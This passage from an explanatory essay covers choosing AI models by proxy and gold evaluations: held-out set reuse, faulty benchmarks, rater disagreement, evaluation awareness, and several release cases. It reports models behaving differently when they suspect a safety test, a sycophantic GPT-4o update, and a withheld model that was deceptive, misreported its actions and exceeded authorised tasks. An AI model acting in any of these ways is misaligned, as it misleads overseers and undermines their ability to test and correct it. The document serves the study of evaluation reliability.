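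More scores differed than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, but Roelofs and colleagues caution that their statistical test treats similar submissions as independent. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum and question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

The competitions can't settle that last question, because they already had limits. Blum and Hardt note that Kaggle restricts how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. Entrants also knew that the private answers would decide the winner, so they had a reason not to tailor their submissions to the public score.

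Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer one explanation for results like these. On average, two of the 66 ImageNet classifiers they compared were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, the value assumed earlier for checkpoints from one run. Much of the chance error in their scores is therefore shared and favours no single model.

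For models fixed in advance, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can measure about 257,000 models to within 1 point if we ignore this similarity. Accounting for it allows roughly four times as many. Mania and colleagues also examined an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10. The models in that search agreed 97.5% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors were independent, so similarity can protect held-out sets in automated searches too.

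Developers' habits may also help. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the last one is effectively using the Ladder.

### Does this reassurance apply to automated search?

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still cites the Kaggle result as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem. But today's automated searches over prompts or agents differ from those competitions in several ways.

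The tests are now much smaller. In 2021, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* noted that machine-learning test sets typically had at least 10,000 items. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and an AIME exam has 15. Sampling errors on 500 items are about 4.5 times as large as on 10,000.

The search may also have access to much more than a total score. Some prompt optimisers read the individual questions that a candidate failed. If a yes-or-no test is marked item by item, a single submission that answers "yes" throughout would reveal every answer. Even a total can reveal a lot if it is precise enough. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes how an entrant worked out hidden labels from reported values of log-loss, a score based on predicted probabilities. The attack achieved a perfect score in the first stage of a cancer-screening competition and fourth place out of 848.

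A program can also store every earlier result and combine the features of many high scorers, as the majority vote does. People rarely search so systematically. Whether such a program's candidates make similar enough errors to limit the damage from reusing the held-out set is an empirical question.

The recent evidence is mixed and does not cover the largest searches. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches over the settings of conventional learning algorithms. A search overtunes when its final setting does worse on outside data than one it had chosen earlier. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, which is somewhat reassuring, but these searches did not involve a language model reading its own failures.

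The loops described earlier, in which models rewrote their own instructions, are closer to current practice. Hu and Tang found far less inflation with 256 selection items than with 16, but each loop compared at most about 80 rewrites.

It is unclear how much 8,000 comparisons would inflate the score. If the search only picked the luckiest candidate, inflation would be about 1.6 times as large as with 80 comparisons. If it accumulated luck as the majority vote does, inflation could be ten times as large. Given this uncertainty, a company running such a search should limit its access to the gold set, even though most human competitors did little harm.

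### Working rules

**One safeguard is to set a query budget and fix the form of the answers.** The counting argument shows how much protection different limits provide. Suppose the company has 1,000 gold items and wants to check 20 candidates. The table gives the margin of error that holds for all the measured scores at once with 95% confidence, even if the developer used every answer in the most damaging way.

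| What the developer learns after each check | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 20 candidates are fixed | 5.8 points |
| Pass or fail, stopping after the second failure | 6.7 points |
| Pass or fail, with no limit on failures | 9.4 points |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 17.5 points |
| Exact score | 26.0 points |

These are worst cases, and typical errors should be much smaller. The second row resembles SparseValidate, a simpler algorithm by Dwork and colleagues that gives yes-or-no answers and limits how many of them can signal a problem. Dividing the 1,000 items into 20 fresh sets of 50 would give a margin of 25.9 points, almost as bad as reusing the whole set with exact scores. For a developer with few gold labels, coarse answers from one large set are therefore better than many tiny fresh sets.

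The budget should cover the whole project. If every team or search agent gets its own 20 checks and they share what they learn, they can get around the limit, as a Kaggle entrant can with several accounts.

**Keep the test items in tiers.** *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a four-way split of the data, which a company could adapt as follows.

| Tier | What developers see | How often |
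|---|---|---|
| Training set | Everything | No limit |
| Development set | Marks on every item | No limit |
| Gold set | Pass or fail | Until the budget runs out |
| Final set | The score of the released model | Once |

The company should run an automated search on the development set and evaluate only the finalists on the gold set. If engineers read failures on the gold set to find out what went wrong, they should move those items to the development set afterwards.

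The company should retire a held-out set when its budget is used up, or earlier if its items leak. Thresholdout applies the budget rule by answering no further queries.

Waiting for visible inflation is riskier. The company could compare the current model's gain over the starting model on the old gold set with its gain on new items. If there are 1,000 old items and 300 new ones, and the two models differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference between the gains is 2.9 points, so inflation of less than about 6 points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

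The company can prepare replacements in advance by collecting one large pool of items at the start, dividing it at random and opening one part at a time. A retired part can become development data. The company also needs new items now and then, because the faults customers encounter change and an old pool gradually stops representing them.

Replacing a set more often makes its scores more trustworthy but doesn't necessarily lead to better models. In an exploratory test with three runs, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every round, and the final gain was no higher.

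## What if the gold evaluation is wrong?

Every check so far has treated the gold evaluation as closer to the target than the proxy is. But experts make systematic mistakes, answer keys contain errors, and some test scripts reject correct work. A two-line model shows how this affects a comparison:

proxy score = target + shared error + proxy's own error

gold score = target + shared error + gold evaluation's own error

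Inflation is the proxy score minus the gold score. The target and the shared error cancel, leaving the proxy's own error minus the gold evaluation's own error. A gap can therefore come from error in the gold evaluation, and comparing the two scores cannot detect an error they share.

Checkpoint D scored 80 on the company's script and 61 with its engineers. In the table, the target is the share of D's repairs that really serve customers, which nobody can observe directly.

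| Hidden fault in the gold evaluation | Target | Measured gap | Real gap between proxy and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 19 points | 19 points |
| Engineers reject some good repairs as a matter of taste | 65 | 19 points | 15 points |
| Engineers miss security holes that the script also misses | 55 | 19 points | 25 points |

More labels from the same engineers can't distinguish these cases. If the engineers' bias is b and a single mark has variance v, the typical error of an average over n labels is √(b² + v/n), and only v/n shrinks as n grows. In the last row, where b is 6 points, going from 100 labels to 10,000 reduces the typical error only from 7.7 points to 6.0. The 95% interval narrows from 51–71 to 60–62, so it no longer contains the true value of 55.

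Shared error also makes a proxy look more accurate than it is. Suppose that across a pool of checkpoints, the target and the shared error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement's own error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If all of these are independent, the proxy and gold scores correlate at 0.89 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.67 with the target.

### Test scripts that reject correct work

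When a developer checks a proxy against a public benchmark, the benchmark's faults become errors in the gold scores. SWE-bench Verified had many such faults even though experts had screened it. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 for the Verified set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit that found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered.

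In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test requires a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests check functionality that isn't in the description. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model often failed, and those with faulty tests make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Even at 16%, if those tests reject every correct repair, a checkpoint that truly solves 80% of the problems will score about 67%. A perfectly accurate proxy would then appear inflated by 13 points.

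These faults can also favour a contaminated model, because a model that remembers the fix can pass a faulty problem that an equally capable model fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software release that had introduced it. To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced reference fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks, though this doesn't show how much of the benchmark they had seen.

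OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Because the filter screened every task, this estimate describes the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%, so comparing the two would wrongly make Pro look like the sounder benchmark.

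The best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tests are too lenient, so incomplete repairs pass them. The engineers judged leniency to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents judged it to be in 4.1%. Models could also have passed broken tasks by looking up the known fix, as Cursor's audit found. Faults in a gold evaluation can therefore raise scores as well as lower them.

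### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote and peer-reviewed. Based on second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, initially estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

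Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. The earlier reviews may have found so few errors because a person checking a written solution tends to follow its reasoning, while a model that solves the problem independently will get a different answer if the key is wrong.

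Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar. A customer choosing by the old scores would usually have picked a similar model, because the faults had lowered every model's score. The faults were a bigger problem for claims about what models can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems the models of the time could collectively solve with repeated attempts. It cited the original estimate that 7% of problems were faulty. If far more than 7% were faulty, some problems that seemed out of reach may have had no answer that the grader would accept.

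Models can also look for faults before a benchmark's release. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and asks it to find contradictions between them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the instructions require drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grading script checks for drug names. Experts had reviewed that benchmark in several rounds, yet its authors confirmed 12 defects that the audit had found.

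A second benchmark, BIXBench, provides a more independent test because experts had already revised 17 of the 50 bioinformatics tasks that Tu and colleagues audited. The revisions addressed 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of them exactly, while the best single model identified 13. All five also found that one reference program silently drops two samples, a problem the experts had not flagged.

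The five-model audit cost less than $15, but an expert still has to sort its 383 findings, many of which are duplicates, minor points or matters of scientific judgement. An auditing model may also make the same mistakes as the candidates, and then recommend changing a correct answer to match theirs. For disputed answers, it is safer to have an expert solve the problem without seeing what any model wrote.

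### Choosing the raters

Even gold labels without mistakes depend on whose judgement they record. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each rated by two paid crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time. The six models still ranked in the same order under either group's labels.

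That agreement was partly luck. When Jha resampled the items and recalculated both rankings, at least one model changed place in 28% of the resamples. Switching groups shifted each model's win rate by a different amount, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbouring models 0.8 points apart therefore had a 38% chance of swapping.

Larger leaderboards are more likely to contain a swap because they have more neighbouring pairs and smaller gaps between neighbours. The gaps shrink because the table spreads the models evenly over the same range of win rates, however many there are. If q is the chance that one neighbouring pair swaps, the chance of at least one swap among K models is about 1 − (1 − q)^(K−1).

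| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 99.9% |

Jha treats the match between the table's first row and the 28% from resampling as support for the other rows. The match may be a coincidence, because the six real models were not evenly spaced and the same formula gives about 61% with their actual gaps. The percentages for larger leaderboards are therefore rough, though the direction is not in doubt.

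Jha also found that three model judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points, which may reflect an error that the judges and the crowd share. If a company selects by a model judge and checks the choice with crowdworkers, the judge and the crowdworkers may agree partly because of preferences that experts don't have. This may happen because developers train these judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not test that explanation. The experts are not a perfect standard either, since the two experts rating an item gave different labels about half the time.

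### Models that recognise a safety test

Even when experts grade a safety evaluation well, the behaviour they grade can be misleading. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers showed each model 746 records of tests and real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. AUROC here is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model did best.

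Comparisons between models need care. Questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. They also found that every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, so changing the mix of conversations can change which model looks most aware.

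A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in an evaluation in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

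Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in all six it separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Such a classifier may only detect differences in format, which the model may not use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

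The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This could be because suspicion made it more careful, or because the most blatant hazards both look like tests and are the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to carry out a dangerous pour, and did so.

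Experiments that alter models' awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work in which removing a model's explicit reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises another experiment, in which researchers directly strengthened or weakened models' awareness. The effect on safety differed in size and direction between models.

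Suppose the whole difference in *SayDo* were causal, and two checkpoints each acted unsafely 39% of the time in real use. If the older one classified 10% of the test episodes as likely tests, it would score 37.5%. If the newer one classified half of them that way, it would score 31.5% and appear 6 points safer. Adding episodes would make this false lead look more certain. A safety test used as the proxy could show the same lead, because the checkpoints would detect that test too. The proxy and gold evaluations would then wrongly agree that the newer checkpoint is safer.

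Developers can check for this by comparing tests with real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during its developer's safety evaluations with how often it does so in deployment. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

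A more direct remedy is to make the test resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in production traffic. In simulated deployments, they were within 2.6 times the production rate. One way to build such a test is to delete the end of a real conversation and have the new model continue it. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

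### Finding errors in the gold evaluation

A second gold source helps if its errors have different causes from the first's. For example, the company could compare its engineers' verdicts with the faults that customers report after a release. When two independent audits look for faults in the same benchmark, their overlap also indicates how many faults both missed. Suppose the first audit finds 40 faults and the second finds 50, with 25 in common. The first audit caught half of what the second found, so it probably caught half of all the faults. That suggests 80 in total, of which 15 are still undiscovered.

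If the two audits tend to miss the same faults, the true number of faults is higher. Both reviews of SWE-bench Pro examined only the 286 tasks that the automatic filter had flagged, so neither could find a fault the filter had missed. The engineers formed their own view of each task before reading the pipeline's analysis, which made the reviews more independent.

Known-answer items measure the raters' own error, as METR's already-merged human patches did. The company can mix repairs that it knows to be good or bad into the engineers' queue. If they accept 80% of the good ones, 10% of the bad ones and 61% of checkpoint D's, the corrected score is

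(0.61 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 73%

The correction is imprecise when there are few known items. With 50 good repairs, the 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points, and errors up to that size would put the corrected score between about 67% and 79%. The correction also assumes that the engineers treat D's repairs as they treat the known ones.

Planted faults can reveal some shared errors too. The company can put known security holes into some repairs and see whether both the script and the engineers accept those repairs. This only works for faults that somebody has thought to plant.

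Published audits let other people correct their own results, but the choice of which items to audit can create another selection effect. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two faulty problems found during an evaluation of GPT-5.2 models. The correction gave GPT-5.2 Pro credit for both. If developers check the answer key only when their own model fails, each correction can only raise that model's score, and they won't notice when grading was too lenient on answers marked correct.

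An audit, like expert re-grading, should therefore include passes as well as failures. The auditors should decide each correction without knowing which candidates it favours, then re-score the whole pool. Epoch AI's changelog gives the number of problems corrected and removed in each part of FrontierMath and links to the old version, so readers can tell which version a published score refers to.

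## Have these checks caught bad choices of released models?

Most of the studies so far compared candidates after the fact, when no release depended on the result. To affect a real release, a developer has to run the check before the decision and act on the result. Developers rarely publish enough to show whether they did this, but in a few cases from 2025 and 2026 they published almost enough.

### An update that users liked

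In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update.

The two main proxies were offline evaluations and an A/B test. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old model. Both proxies generally favoured the update.

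The closest thing to a gold evaluation was what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which in-house experts spend time talking to a model before launch. Some said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later said this was the wrong call.

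The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The A/B test probably missed the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating as the training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to reward answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the A/B test counts that as an improvement. A larger A/B test would have had the same bias.

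OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. An immediate rating can't capture a harm that develops over many conversations. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and give users more control over the model's personality.

The second account promises these changes to the release process:

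- OpenAI will treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy evaluations will become part of the release process.
- Some models will go through an "alpha" phase, in which users who opt in can give feedback before launch.
- Spot checks and interactive testing will count for more in the final decision.
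- OpenAI will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and its tests of whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- It will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it allows the experts' doubts to stop a launch. A sycophancy evaluation should catch the same fault if it recurs, but the next fault may be one that nobody has written a test for.

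Acting on vague doubts can also mean rejecting good updates, and OpenAI's accounts don't let us estimate how often that would happen. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. It also gives no scores, so we can't calculate the update's inflation. The rollback does imply some selection regret, since OpenAI judged the previous version to be better than the one it chose.

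### Testing 27 variants in private

Developers can also select models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, where voters don't see the models' names. Developers could test several unreleased variants there, publish the best one's score and keep the others secret. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these variants. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 64 private models from ten providers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 including those on the vision leaderboard.

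Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejects the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew they could test several models at once.

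The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

Most of this disagreement is about what to count. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. The earlier formula for the winner's lead can separate luck from real differences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points. The table shows the winner's expected lead over the average variant, first when all the variants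 are equally good and then when their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Variants tested | Equally good: luck | Spread of 20 points: real advantage | Spread of 20 points: luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

For 50 equally good variants, the table gives 14 points, which is close to LMArena's 11. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 from an approximation that overestimates for pools of this size. When the variants differ in quality, almost all of the winner's lead is real, meaning that voters would prefer the winner again. LMArena is therefore right that luck explains little of a 50-point gain. But a developer who can test 27 variants has a large advantage over one who submits a single model, and the public ranking doesn't show how many each developer tried.

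Singh and colleagues also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the gap's standard error is about 15 points, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. With two copies, doing so would raise the published score by about 6 points on average.

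Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059 on Arena, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. Both versions had done well on internal tests, each slightly ahead on different benchmarks. The Arena scores would have given Cohere a reason to choose the higher-scoring version, but only if Arena votes reflect what Cohere's customers want.

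In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena said it is good if pre-release testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable if those preferences are the target, but choosing models this way can go wrong. For example, users preferred a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

A training experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how specific such gains can be. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that a model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The flat MMLU score is only weak evidence that the gain was worthless, because a model can become better at conversation without learning more facts.

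### A score from a different model

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1,417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). That score put it in second place. The downloadable model was a different version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April after LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

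Luck is very unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. Judging by Singh and colleagues' submissions, models in their part of the ranking are about four points apart. At that spacing, 30 places would be more than 100 points, whereas luck would add about 13 points to the score of the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants. Models may be closer together at the top of the ranking, and The Decoder notes that the gaps between models are often marginal, so the drop in quality may be smaller than the drop in rank suggests.

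Re-scoring the same votes under another metric had given an early warning. The experimental model fell from second place to fifth under LMArena's "style control", which adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting. In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. But style control could only re-rank the experimental model, so LMArena had to collect votes on the released model to find out how good it was.

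Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and attributed uneven results elsewhere to early problems in setting up the model. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

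The fresh votes arrived within days of the release, too late for anyone who had already chosen Llama 4 based on its rank. Checking that the tested model and the released model were the same would have been much simpler and would have prevented the confusion.

The leaderboard's current rules include such a check. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, requires developers who first release a model on the site to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two models differ. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes.

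In 2025, LMArena planned to require 2,000 fresh votes for models chosen from more than ten variants. Scoring a model on only those votes would remove the luck that helped it get chosen, but adding them to 3,000 earlier votes would leave 60% of that luck in the score.

Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Under the 2026 policy, developers can still test several variants and see the results privately, so outsiders can't tell how many variants the developer chose from.

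### Choosing by a safety score

A developer or customer may also choose a model partly because it scores well on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether those scores measure safety or general ability. It calculates how closely each safety benchmark's scores, across dozens of chat models, follow the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the benchmarks correlate highly with capabilities, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

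If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores. Picking the highest scorer from a wide pool will then mostly mean picking the most capable model. One way to separate the two is to predict each model's safety score from its capability, using a fit to the other models, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.

| Model | Safety score | Score predicted from capability | Excess |
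|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82 | 80 | +2 |
| Y | 76 | 70 | +6 |

Y's developer has the better claim to have improved safety specifically. But if the benchmark measures the target well, a customer should still choose X, because it behaves safely more often. A high correlation therefore weakens claims about safety research more than it weakens the case for using the benchmark to choose a model. It becomes a problem for choosing a model when capability raises the score without making the model safer, which could happen if more capable models are better at recognising safety tests and behave well only during them.

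*Safetywashing* acknowledges that a low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee a good benchmark either. A benchmark that assigned random scores would not correlate with capability.

The correlation will be much lower among checkpoints from one training run because they differ little in capability, an effect called range restriction. Differences in their safety scores then come mostly from something other than capability, which could be real differences in behaviour or noise.

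Some measures of safety can get worse as models become more capable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Mint adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe.

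The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was better on "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. She described a trade-off, and the two results may well be connected, since training a model to keep going until it finishes a task could also make it carry on when it should stop and ask for permission. If OpenAI had selected only for completed tasks, it might have counted some of this overreach as success.

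Here OpenAI ran the check before release and acted on the result. This is consistent with its 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but the promise may not have caused the decision, because OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

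All three press reports draw on the same Wall Street Journal article, and none gives the test scores or the threshold, so we can't tell how far the model fell short or how reliable the tests were. Users' experience settled the question for GPT-4o, but it won't here because this model never reached users.

OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable. If OpenAI trains the model until it passes the same tests, those tests become a proxy, and OpenAI will need new scenarios to check whether it has fixed the behaviour.

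### Which cases become public

The public record contains mostly large, visible mistakes, so these cases are not a random sample of release decisions. The problem with the GPT-4o update became public because it was easy to notice and hundreds of millions of people could use the update. Outsiders could check Llama 4 because Meta had released the model. If a company picks a checkpoint that repairs 3% fewer faults than the best one in its pool, customers are unlikely to find out, and the selection regrets measured in experiments are often only a few points.

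The record can also make a check look better than it is. Suppose developers make 100 release decisions, of which 10 are bad. Expert testers have doubts about 6 of the bad models and 18 of the 90 good ones.

| | Bad models | Good models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers had doubts | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Testers had no doubts | 4 | 72 | 76 |

If the company releases all 100 models and only the bad ones make the news, outsiders will learn that testers had warned against 60% of the bad models, and may conclude that developers should always listen. They won't hear about the 18 false alarms, so they won't know that only 25% of the models testers doubted are bad. If the company instead cancels every doubted release, it avoids 6 bad releases and loses 18 good ones, and outsiders can't tell which of the 24 were bad.

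Cancelling might still be right even if only 25% of the cancelled models would have been bad, as long as a bad release does more than three times as much harm as withholding a good model. But nobody can estimate that percentage from the cases that reach the news. Estimating it would require a record of every decision, including the proxy scores, the testers' verdicts and what happened after each release.

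Singh and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their search for private models, because they sampled ordinary comparisons on the site instead of waiting for a scandal. They found that a few large developers commonly tested several variants in private. But they did not have the variants' final scores, so they could not measure how much selection had raised any particular winner's score.
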